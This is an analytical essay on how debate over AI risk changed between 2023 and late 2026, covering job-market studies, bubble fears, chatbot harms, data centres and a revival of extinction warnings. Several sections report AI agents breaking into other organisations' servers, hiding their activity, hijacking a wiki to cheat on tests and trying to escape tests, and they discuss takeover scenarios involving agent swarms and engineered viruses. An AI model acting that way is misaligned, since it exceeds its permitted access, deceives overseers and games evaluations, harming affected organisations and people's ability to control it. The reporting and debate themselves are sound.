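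There is a good case that something other than AI started the decline. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used American unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each group of occupations were to claim benefits. In exposed occupations the likelihood began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and levelled off afterwards. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022. The launch of ChatGPT seemed to have had a large effect until Frank and colleagues allowed for higher rates hitting exposed occupations harder, after which it explained almost nothing. They also found, from more than ten million LinkedIn profiles, that people who graduated from 2021 onwards were already less likely than earlier graduates to enter exposed jobs.

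These results seriously weaken the claim that AI caused everything that has gone wrong in the job market since November 2022, but do less to weaken the claim that it has recently begun to affect jobs. The insurance records stop in October 2025, divide the economy into only 22 broad groups, and miss many new graduates, who often cannot claim. The job histories stop in December 2024. The Stanford gap kept widening until mid-2026, well after interest rates had peaked. According to SIEPR, when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues added controls for other causes, the fall among young workers became notable only in 2024, by which time the models were much better and more companies used them.

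Brynjolfsson and his colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they take education into account, that some of it began before AI was in wide use, and that it is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and say they cannot show how much of the gap AI caused.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI has hurt young workers most. In November 2026 the French credit insurer Coface and a research group, the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs, reported on vacancies in France. According to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026), they found that for every additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI, vacancies had grown 12.4% less since ChatGPT's launch than in less exposed jobs in the same sector. The figures for Germany and Sweden were similar. Vacancies for people with more than four years' experience were affected about as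 much as those for beginners. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a comparable American finding, by Iscenko and Millet, that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022.

These findings could be consistent with the Stanford ones. A company that stops recruiting at every level still employs its experienced staff, so its vacancies fall for everyone while its headcount falls mainly among young workers. The cause may instead be something that affects all office work, such as interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic.

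Studies of whole countries show much smaller effects. SIEPR reports that between 2022 and 2026 unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the fifth least exposed. Only 5% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their headcount, and those firms were evenly split between increases and decreases. In Denmark nearly everyone whose employer encourages chatbots uses them, yet researchers have found no measurable effect on earnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the early evidence as "mixed". It cites one study that found writers' earnings on an online platform fell by 5.2% within months of ChatGPT's release, and another that found demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%.

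In an Anthropic report on its own workforce, which People Matters covered in *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%*, about a third of the managers of machine-learning teams said they were hiring less because of AI. The total number of technical hires still grew. Anthropic is not a typical company, since it makes AI tools and its staff use them more than almost anyone, but if other firms come to resemble it, beginners will be the ones who have trouble getting hired.

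The studies therefore support a narrower warning than Amodei's. Young people seem to be finding it harder to enter certain occupations, and AI has plausibly been part of the reason since about 2024, but nobody has found mass unemployment.

### The bubble

A second worry was that AI would disappoint and cause the stock market to fall. It spread in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Altman had boasted that the model felt like "a PhD-level expert" in every subject and had made him feel useless. Users ran into bugs, and OpenAI had cut off access to its older models, a decision it soon reversed. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* notes that GPT-5 nevertheless got the best scores yet on standard tests.

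At the White House, David Sacks announced that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that the leading companies' models were at similar levels, whereas the pessimists had expected one model to improve itself and leave the rest behind. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks was right that the similarity between models was evidence against a sudden breakaway by one company, but Krishnan went much too far. A badly managed launch shows that people expected too much of one product, but it doesn't show that progress has stopped. Frank and colleagues cite measurements showing that the length of tasks models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024.

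Later that month, newspapers reported that a project at MIT had found that 95% of companies' AI pilots had failed, and technology shares fell. Most readers misunderstood the figure, which includes all the organisations that never ran a pilot. The researchers had reviewed some 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 managers. They estimated that 60% of organisations had looked into an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had tried one out and 5% had put one into regular use with a measurable benefit. About one in four of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. The researchers also found that many employees were using ordinary chatbots at work on their own initiative, which the 95% left out.

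Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, made the fullest version of the argument in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* (2026). He considers fear of mass job losses as speculative as fear of extinction. He thinks both make a financial crisis more likely, because politicians who expect AI to transform everything do not question the money going into it. The eight most valuable American companies, all heavily invested in AI, make up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500. He expected large technology companies to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, and to borrow more and more of it from lightly regulated private lenders. Many of those loans fall due within a few years, so there could still be a crash if AI pays off later than that.

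This last step is his best, because it does not depend on AI being weak. Britain's railway investors lost fortunes in the 1840s on lines that later carried millions of passengers. Scherer weakens the argument somewhat by also insisting that the technology hardly works. He says that AI agents repeat and amplify the errors of the language models inside them, and that these errors can never be fixed. He also relies on an experiment in which programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, but it involved 16 experienced people working on software they already knew well. SIEPR lists other experiments in which programmers worked 10% to 56% faster, though it agrees that no gain is visible in national productivity figures yet.

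Scherer makes a stronger case about "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for dismissals they would have made anyway. SIEPR also describes the practice, as do Frank and colleagues. Employers who hired too many people during the pandemic look more competent if they say that AI has replaced those workers. Exaggerated talk of job losses can therefore lead to dismissals even if the software cannot do the work.

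Talk of a bubble bothered people who warn about extinction less than might be expected. "Thank God we have more time," the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish told Lovely. But that talk also shrank their audience, since a politician who thinks the industry is about to collapse has little reason to prepare for superintelligence.

### Children, data centres and hackers

In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that the chatbot had discouraged him from confiding in them and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI had designed it to keep people talking. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In September his father testified in the Senate and OpenAI introduced parental controls. In October California passed a law on companion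 chatbots.

Parents understood the danger at once, without any theory of machine intelligence, but the wider evidence is thin. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users show explicit signs of planning suicide in a given week, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million users. This estimate can't be used to determine whether chatbots make people safer or less safe, because people who are already desperate may be more likely to turn to one. A lawsuit can establish what happened in one family's case, but determining the wider effect would require comparing chatbot users with similar people who did not use them.

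Opposition to data centres started locally, with complaints about noise, water and the cost of electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Their effect on household bills is less clear. Demand from data centres has pushed up prices in some regional markets, but the laboratory also found that, up to 2024, states where demand grew fastest tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. Even so, in November 2025 two Democrats won seats on Georgia's utility commission after campaigning mainly on electricity bills.

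Data centres gave people with different fears a common target. Scherer notes that Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Eliezer Yudkowsky all support a halt to building them. People who want lower electricity bills can sign the same petition as people who want to prevent superintelligence, but only the first group would be satisfied if the companies built their own power stations.

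In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. It said that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model to a group of large technology companies so that they could repair their software first. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos independently, and the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company.

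Unlike the fear of a bubble, the fear of cyberattack assumes that AI works extremely well. It also differs from the usual extinction warning, because the enemy is a criminal or a foreign government that has got hold of the model. Governments already have agencies for dealing with both, so this danger was easy for them to accept. Kyle had renamed his institute with this kind of danger in mind.

### Why the subject changed

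Extinction may have lost its place in the debate because people heard in spring 2023 that the danger was urgent, then got used to the idea as two years passed without a catastrophe. This is a milder and more plausible version of some people's view that AI disappointed everyone. Disappointment fits August 2025, when GPT-5 appeared, but it fits most of the other dates badly. By then Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, the Paris summit was six months past and both institutes had new names. Disappointment also can't explain the reaction to Mythos.

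Electoral politics fits the official record better. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's executive order on AI, and he did so on his first day back in office in January 2025. Vance spoke in Paris three weeks later. Britain had also changed its government. Sunak had taken a personal interest in the risk of extinction, while the new ministers urgently wanted economic growth. But elections cannot explain why France and India chose the themes they did, or why Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed a bill that his own party had passed. All these governments wanted AI companies to invest in their territory, and most of those companies were already in California.

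The companies' commercial interest grew with the sums at stake. Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, but two years later he told senators that making companies get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". Executives who hoped to sell shares had good reason to stop predicting mass unemployment, and Axios reported their change of tone in that context. Commercial interest explains why the companies went quiet, but not why the public began to talk about Adam Raine, electricity bills and a stock-market crash, since no AI company wanted those discussed.

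Some campaigners deliberately shifted their focus away from existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues advised them to talk about jobs and children because existential risk had moved people least in every group they tested. Their paper appeared in 2025, so it cannot explain what governments did before then, and campaigners were not responsible for the Raine case or the price of electricity. But the campaigners' choice probably helped those subjects spread once events had drawn attention to them.

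Competition between governments for investment, which Trump's election intensified, explains more of the shift than the other three explanations do. It began early enough to explain the change, and it affected the institutions that had taken up the risk of extinction in 2023. The newer worries had separate causes, so they do not form a single story about AI. A bubble is a danger only if companies have oversold AI, whereas Mythos was alarming only because Anthropic apparently had not exaggerated what it could do.

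None of these explanations fits autumn 2025 well. Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence both came out within weeks of the disappointment over GPT-5 and found large audiences. Some members of Congress were also becoming interested in AGI. Ministers and executives had dropped the warning about extinction, but its supporters had not, and a politician could adopt it alongside the newer worries. Sanders had already published a report claiming that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years, a number his staff got by asking ChatGPT. In February 2026 he told the Senate that superintelligent AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and shortly afterwards he went to see Yudkowsky.

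## The return of extinction warnings, July to November 2026

For most of two years, people who warned of extinction had seemed to be losing the argument, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Most attention had gone to AI's economic promise and dangers. That changed in the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed a series of break-ins by their own models, and in September, when a 27-year-old researcher resigned.

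### The break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the first of several such disclosures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, and Meta reported a similar breach on 5 August, according to Financial Express. Google confirmed three cases on 18 September, when the debate was already well under way.

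New details kept the Hugging Face story in the news. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). The agents targeted 41 servers and tried to hide their activity (Dagens PS's *Anthropic-chefen*). In early September Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it to cheat in tests (LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*).

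Until July, people warning of extinction had to rely mostly on laboratory demonstrations and thought experiments, but after that they could cite a real attack by AI agents on a company.

Not everyone took the break-ins as evidence of extinction risk. TechCentral.ie's column *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* argues that a language model has no mind and so cannot decide to wipe anyone out, and that the breach showed agents imitating hackers against very poor security. Whether the agents have minds makes little difference to Hugging Face, because they got into its systems either way. The argument about poor security is stronger, and security specialists made a similar one. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports their view that the incidents call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

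Some people in the industry asked for restraint before September, but none of them set off a panic. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that month that AGI was only a few years away and called for a global watchdog led by the United States. Musk told *The Economist* that humans would lose control in about ten years.

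### Five days in September

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned because both companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said executives chose their words to sound sensible in the press, but he heard them express fear in private. He also said that OpenAI had not understood what was at stake, and that Anthropic had, but thought it must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

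Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about a superintelligence that emerged from recursive self-improvement. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried (TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*).

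Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the 10% figure on the BBC's *Newsnight* the following evening, but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* helps reconcile the two remarks by explaining that researchers may say 10% as shorthand for being very unsure about a technology without precedent. Outsiders hear it as they would a crash estimate from an aircraft maker's head of safety.

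On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within a year. The first of his three proposals was that companies should let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic said it would bring in people from Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would give the BBC a date. More than 100 people who work in AI signed a letter asking that such evaluators be independent of the companies they assess. That same week the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic declined to comment.

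Amodei also wanted the companies to coordinate the pace of development, and Altman and Musk quickly said they agreed. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to offer customers less. In a California lawsuit on 18 September, plaintiffs accused the leading companies of making such an agreement, arguing that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions worth less. The suit may fail because publicly supporting coordination is very different from making a binding agreement, but it shows why Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable way to work together".

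His last proposal was international cooperation, including with China, which he admitted would be difficult. Coxon welcomed the essay and told the BBC that a slowdown had to include China, according to *Eski Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon BBC'ye konuştu*, a Turkish report of the interview.

### An old forecast with new requests

Almost nothing in the forecast was new. Hinton had given similar odds for years, Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Amodei had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter that mentioned "human extinction" alongside inequality and misinformation (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*). They asked for better whistleblower protection.

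The research group AI Impacts had also surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, but did not publish the results until September 2026. SMARTmania reports that the 1,489 people who answered the question on extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, gave a median probability of 10% and an average of 18%. Hubinger's estimate was therefore not unusual, although it covered only deaths within the next ten years. Only one in ten of the researchers contacted took part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply.

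The main rebuttal, that the warnings were hype, was familiar too. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* suggested in 2023 that the one-sentence statement on extinction might be "more of the same hype".

Apart from the break-ins, the change was in what the companies' leaders were willing to endorse. In 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement that committed them to no action. Now Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow down together with other laboratories, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for voluntary slowdowns until the companies had shared safety standards. The request for embedded evaluators was also specific enough that outsiders could check whether evaluators were in the building with access to the models.

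Still, these were mostly offers to slow down if everyone else did. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much the race is a coordination problem, and that any of them could stop on its own. A couple of weeks before the warnings, Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang attended a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, where the American government urged other countries to regulate AI lightly.

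### Why it spread this time

Coxon's post had 142 million views within about a day and a half, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Amodei and others had been telling the same journalists much the same thing for years, so the message alone can't explain the post's reach.

The break-ins are the most obvious explanation. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned with the warning that "the world is in peril" and said he meant to study poetry, as the commentator Andrew Doyle recalls. His warning did not set off a national argument, but one from Coxon, a much more junior colleague, did so seven months later, after the break-ins. The comparison isn't perfect, because Sharma warned of peril in general, whereas Coxon accused two named companies and said what he expected to happen. But the break-ins gave people who knew nothing about alignment a reason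 to think the companies might lose control.

Coxon's timing also helped, whether or not he planned it. OpenAI had just released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, had suggested that the age of AGI might be starting. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, note that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said days before that AI was entering a frightening, uncontrollable phase.

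His status as an insider mattered mainly because of who agreed with him. He was a junior employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, according to Axios, or only since July, according to TechSpot. But Zeteo found that many people who still worked at the big laboratories, some of them in safety jobs, replied to his post in agreement, as if they had known it all along. Companies usually respond to a departing employee's criticism by saying how seriously they take safety. This time the man in charge of the problem said publicly that the critic was right and that there was no plan.

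Insiders also see models weeks before anyone else. That is a reason to listen to them, but it means outsiders cannot check what has frightened them.

Unease about jobs, electricity bills and data centres helps to explain why so many people were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. It can't explain the timing, since none of these changed much that week. In Prospect, Philip Ball wonders whether the posts were simply a final straw. Axios reports that the companies were anxious about public dislike of AI before Coxon said anything.

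Many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares, for either a dreadful gaffe or deliberate fear marketing. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that the posts shocked her but that some of it might be public relations. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the marketing charge at greater length. Even if the charge is right, the share sale only explains why a company might want such a warning to spread, not why the public took this one up.

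My reading of causes has to stop there, because all of these conditions were present at once.

### "Lol"

Many people in the industry were unimpressed. The BBC spoke to several who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, and some replied with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa" (Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*). A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new alarm was exaggerated because it came without details or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

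Fraser's objection is effective against Nate Soares, who says that everyone dying is the most likely outcome, but much less so against Hubinger, who thinks humanity will probably survive the decade. Some of the laughter also had little to do with disbelief. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a safety research company, explained that people in the laboratories had discussed the idea for years. He thinks there are concrete dangers to work on, such as users and hackers bypassing a model's safety restrictions.

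The most common complaint was that Coxon never explained how extinction would happen. When an interviewer pressed him, he mentioned "synthesizing a new virus" or a hacking spree that took down critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) adds that he produced no emails or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, named no project to shut down and suggested no law. These are serious gaps for a whistleblower, because they left officials with nothing to investigate. Amodei's essay four days later was much more useful to them.

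Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* covers both sides of the debate over how AI could cause a catastrophe. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares suggests that it might use an automated laboratory instead. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, replies that a design is only the first step. The sequence, the temperature and the order of the steps all have to be right, and if one is wrong "the whole thing collapses". He says that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

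Larsen's answer addresses who would do the work, but not Xing's point that the work would probably fail. Someone warning of extinction could reply that a superintelligence would be better at biology than anyone alive, but that argument depends on the system's capability and has little to do with viruses. Xing's objection is also stronger against extinction than against a smaller disaster, because a virus that spreads badly could still kill a great many people. GZERO Media relies on this distinction. It expects AI to cause crises, and cites Anthropic's disclosures that Iran had used the company's AI against American ships and that military researchers had tried to use it to create bioweapons, but it doesn't see how such crises would end civilisation.

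Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection. She says a scientific claim must be one that people can prove or disprove, and that otherwise the argument resembles a religious one. She has a point about the 10% figure, because anyone who gives it also sees a 90% chance of being alive in ten years, so survival would not refute them. But smaller claims within the argument can be disproved. For example, if agents stopped trying to escape their tests as they became more capable, that would be evidence against the warnings.

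The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that predictions are guesses, not facts, and are influenced by what people want. She also thinks the executives may be less safe in their bunkers than they imagine, and that they are gambling mostly with other people's lives, like bankers before the 2008 crash. Coxon said nearly the same thing, though Véliz does not believe his forecast.

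### Washington and abroad

Politicians reacted within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and Bernie Sanders called senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. The Republican senator Ted Cruz, who usually talks about beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Senators from both parties also questioned OpenAI about Hugging Face.

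The Pentagon rejected the warning (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*), and President Trump turned down Amodei's proposals at once. He called fear of rogue AI a hoax and himself the hoax buster. On Truth Social, he wrote that all AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) President", and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also argued that a slowdown would let China win.

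Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with the heads of leading technology companies, some of whom had asked for an agreement. Under the accord, the Associated Press reported, the companies would police themselves. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, which is close to the first of Amodei's requests. But it is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, and Trump could sign it without conceding that the danger was real.

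Not all conservative commentators followed the president. The Daily Wire saw the warnings as hysteria that would benefit only a few people, and suspected that Coxon's real aim was regulation. Although Doyle readily mocks climate activists, he argued that these warnings deserved a hearing because they came from people who had built the systems.

Chinese officials condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and Beijing saw the proposed slowdown as an attempt to make America's lead permanent. According to GZERO Media, China's leaders worry less about doomsday than about AI weakening the Communist Party's control or helping foreign spies. If so, America and China may be able to cooperate against hackers long before they agree about superintelligence. In Britain Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, wrote an open letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to seek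 a new multinational treaty (Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka uzmanından ürküten uyarı*).

### Interviews from inside the laboratories

After Coxon's resignation, Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with him, published filmed interviews with 12 people who worked or had worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and repeated the figure on 3 October in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post).

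Their reasons for staying or leaving are more informative than their numbers. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers they should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her salary.

Palisade admits that the group is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented. It had filmed 22 interviews and published 12. The BBC's sceptics were also a handful of people a journalist had found. The two sets of interviews show that laboratory staff disagree, but not how many hold each view. Nobody seems to have tested Marks's claim that senior staff worry most.

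The departures continued. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR, warning that self-improving systems would be dangerous if alignment did not keep pace. In early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its products, said he had quit because the company's "culture is broken" (Milmo (2026), in *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning*). His complaint was about how OpenAI is run, so a reader can take it seriously without having any view on extinction.

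By then the backlash also had a term for the warnings, "criti-hype". Ioan Marc Jones applies it to the whole episode in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), published by the British campaign group Pull the Plug, and says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. He is right about the complete loop, since nobody has shown an AI system improving itself without people. But AI already speeds up some of the research that produces better AI, and the people giving the warnings are worried about where that leads.

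### November

In November WIRED asked experts from several fields what worried them about AI. Most thought safeguards were falling behind the technology, according to a summary of the article by Mediafax, a Romanian news agency. The dangers they named were very different. Khlaaf feared that someone would put unreliable models into nuclear operations. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, worried that tools for planning experiments would help people make pathogens. Sayash Kapoor expected hackers to have a temporary advantage over defenders in the next few years. Yoshua Bengio talked about companies and countries competing for domination, and wanted the most advanced work to slow down. John DeNero, who teaches at Berkeley, had noticed students turning to AI sooner instead of struggling with problems themselves.

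After two months of headlines about extinction, the experts WIRED chose were evidently still talking about other things. They came from different fields, though, so the variety of their answers is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. In a survey of AI researchers published that month, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Respondents could have favoured this because of concerns about extinction, hacking or lost jobs.

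People also disagreed about what the midterm elections on 3 November meant. Some people on X claimed that the result was a mandate to stop AI and data centre construction. In a Dossier column first published on the conservative website American Greatness, a columnist who openly favours AI replied that Americans had voted against Amodei's "creepy brand" of AI and not against AI itself. The columnist thinks voters distrust people who say their product might destroy humanity while they hurry to sell it.

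There is little evidence for either claim. The columnist concedes that AI was not the main issue in the election, and relies on a July Gallup poll about jobs and trust in business. That poll predates Coxon's resignation and did not cover voting intentions. People who dislike a data centre because of their electricity bill may never have heard of Amodei. Better evidence would come from contests in which AI was the main difference between the candidates, or from local votes on data centres, where people at least voted on the question directly.

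## What company leaders have said, and whether the warnings are a sales pitch

When an executive says that AI may kill everyone but keeps building it, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", as Axios put it in September 2026. Nobody can observe executives' motives directly, but AI executives have talked about the danger for more than a decade, some since before they had anything to sell.

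Altman posted *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed. Hendrix (2023) and Lima-Strong (2025) published transcripts of two Senate hearings at which he spoke, and he wrote *The Gentle Singularity* a month after the second. Amodei (2023) described his fears to senators in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, and he has since published several essays. Musk and Hassabis have mostly spoken in interviews and at public events.

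| Date | Speaker and occasion | Danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman, blog | Superhuman machines, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Regulation by all governments, with compulsory safeguards |
| July 2017 | Musk, to US state governors | A "fundamental existential risk" | Regulation before a disaster |
| May 2023 | Altman, Senate | "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" | Licences and tests for the most capable models |
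| July 2023 | Amodei, Senate | Biological attacks within a few years; later, perhaps, a "threat to humanity as a whole" | Compulsory tests before release; a secure chip supply |
| October 2023 | Hassabis, *The Guardian* | Risks as serious as climate change | An international body like the UN's climate panel |
| October 2024 | Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace" | Acknowledged, but not the subject | A coalition of democracies that stays ahead |
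| May 2025 | Altman, Senate | An "authoritarian" version of AI prevailing | Infrastructure, and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" |
| June 2025 | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | Misaligned AI; too much power in a few hands | Solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and common |
| January 2026 | Amodei, "The Adolescence of Technology" | AI that escapes control, or helps terrorists and tyrants; lost jobs | Transparency laws; limits on chip exports |
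| July 2026 | Hassabis, essay | AGI within a few years | A global watchdog led by the United States |
| September 2026 | Altman, public remarks | More capable models | Closer work with governments, then a slower pace |
| September 2026 | Amodei, "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Agents taking over the internet | Outside evaluators and a coordinated slowdown |

### Altman

In a 2015 post, Altman wrote that an engineered virus was more likely to strike than a superhuman machine, but less likely to kill everyone. He expected such a machine to destroy people out of indifference, while pursuing some other goal. He thought it was probably decades away but still wanted every government to regulate its development. He proposed that companies regularly show regulators what their systems could do. He also suggested that, beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers with no outside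 connection and get a person's approval for each round of the system's self-improvement. He thanked the people who had read his drafts, "especially Dario" (Amodei).

In December Altman still described the danger as enormous, but his remedy was now a laboratory that he helped to run. In an interview quoted on the website of the Future of Life Institute, he said that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor, and that this was safer than one AI far more powerful than anything else. Zuckerberg made much the same argument in 2026.

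At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman his own sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded by talking about employment and called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, another witness, then told the senators that he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman said only then that he feared the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". He did not use the word "extinction", though two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement that did.

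Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and met what Fortune (2025) described as "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers". Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong wrote that Altman rejected any requirement that developers vet their systems, but this overstates his answer, because Cruz had asked about approval by the government. When another senator asked whether companies could regulate themselves, Altman said no and that "some policy is good", but added that he had grown more afraid of policy going too far. He had reversed his position on prior approval, since the licences he proposed in 2023 were a form of it.

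In 2015, Sam Altman thought the danger from AI was decades away and wanted regulation anyway. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told senators he was confident that AGI would arrive while President Trump was in office, and that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". By then he was asking for less protection from the danger, even though it had come much closer. This reversal is odd if fear of the technology had led him to ask for rules.

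Competition with China may explain part of the change. In 2015 Altman dismissed the worry that regulation would let another country build advanced AI first, saying American companies had a huge head start. Ten years later he told Cruz that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* includes a simpler guess, that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

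A month later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the first step towards a good future was to solve alignment. His example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their long-term interests, whereas in 2015 it had been a machine that wiped people out. Mowshowitz complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers "that everything is going to be fine".

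In September 2026, as OpenAI prepared to release Astra, Altman called the Trump administration's voluntary review of the model a "productive process" and said closer work with governments would matter more as AI advanced, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Ten days later, he agreed with Amodei about slowing down. He was now asking for more than he had in 2025, but less than the licensing agency he had called for in 2023.

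### Amodei

In July 2023 Amodei told senators that AI already had problems with bias, privacy and misinformation, and that within two or three years it might help people carry out biological attacks. He said that further ahead, systems that acted on their own might threaten humanity. He called this danger "at least potentially real" but too abstract for legislators to tackle directly, so he asked them to start with biology, partly as practice. He wanted new models to pass compulsory safety tests before release. He wrote that the tests might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

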